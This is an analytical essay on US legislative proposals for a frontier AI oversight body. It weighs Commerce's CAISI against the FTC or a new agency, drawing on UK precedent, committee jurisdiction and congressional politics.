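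Congress has proposed to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then to bypass it. A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have written CAISI into law with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. It would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, ten times the annual amount Congress told the FTC to spend on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

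When FRONTIER followed in July, it left out the money and the special pay and didn't mention CAISI. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill created the new Under Secretary's office only through one line in the definitions. The office's staff would have had 180 days to write the main rules, and some of that time would have gone on finding an Under Secretary and setting up the office. The post is about the July text, and legislators can add a budget to a bill later. But putting frontier oversight in a more technical department doesn't necessarily give that department any technical staff.

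### A new body or an existing one

The practical case for using an existing agency is that it can start sooner, because it already has staff, offices, lawyers and procedures that have held up in court. Britain followed this reasoning with online harms. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the government proposed a new regulator in April 2019 but later gave the powers to Ofcom, in keeping with its preference for existing regulators. By 2021 the government had acknowledged some drawbacks of leaving AI to existing regulators, including overlapping mandates and contradictory approaches in different sectors.

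Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in Britain. A principle sets a goal and leaves the company to work out how to meet it. For example, a regulator might require a developer to keep its model safe from a well-funded thief, without specifying the locks and passwords. The regulator can then expect more as models improve without waiting for Parliament. But its staff have to judge whether a company has done enough, which is harder than checking items off a list. Developers might find those judgments hard to predict, especially in the first few years.

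A new agency could hire for that kind of judgement from the start, and it wouldn't inherit an existing regulator's disputes over censorship. Some American proposals go much further than a small specialist body. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A department of that rank would have standing and probably money, but Congress would first have to agree on a far more radical law.

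Senator Michael Bennet came closest to combining content regulation with frontier oversight. In 2023 he urged Congress to create a new independent agency for both AI and digital platforms, citing the FTC and the FDA as successful specialist agencies (Office of Senator Bennet (2023)). He evidently saw the two subjects as related. After *Slaughter*, however, such an agency probably couldn't be both independent and able to enforce rules.

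### Committees and politics

Legislators' choices are limited evidence of agencies' competence, because Congress doesn't simply compare the agencies and pick the best one. Each committee oversees particular agencies, so its members have a reason to write bills that keep a subject under their committee's oversight. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, for instance, said they were preparing their text "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction".

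The FRONTIER Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Energy and Commerce oversees the FTC, while Science oversees the standards agency that houses CAISI. As IAPP notes, Trahan and the bill's original Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, both sit on the Energy and Commerce subcommittee for commerce and trade, which handles FTC business. They could have chosen the FTC without giving up influence, so their decision not to is slightly better evidence against the agency than the same decision by legislators with no connection to it.

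Jurisdiction may better explain why CAISI disappeared. In June the Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Obernolte may have left CAISI out of FRONTIER a month later because another committee was already dealing with it. Nobody appears to have said so publicly, but if so, the omission had little to do with the quality of the centre's staff.

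The three federal proposals also aren't independent judgements. Trahan worked on both the June draft and FRONTIER, and the other sponsors could read those texts before publishing their own. Once a serious bill has named a department, later drafters can avoid an argument by naming the same one. Other governments make similar choices for convenience, as when Britain moved AISI to the Cabinet Office with the rest of the AI portfolio.

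Congress may soon rearrange its committees. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control on 3 January 2027. In a letter, Senator John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for Senate majority leader to consider a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). One of them, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and stronger oversight by existing committees, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). A new committee might prefer a new agency that answers mainly to it, even though the FTC and Commerce would be as competent as before.

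The choice of Commerce does not reflect confidence in the people who run it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has promised to investigate what he calls "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the department in a dispute involving the chip maker Nvidia (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Democrats wrote most of the three proposals, and at least two of those would let the Commerce Secretary stop a frontier model.
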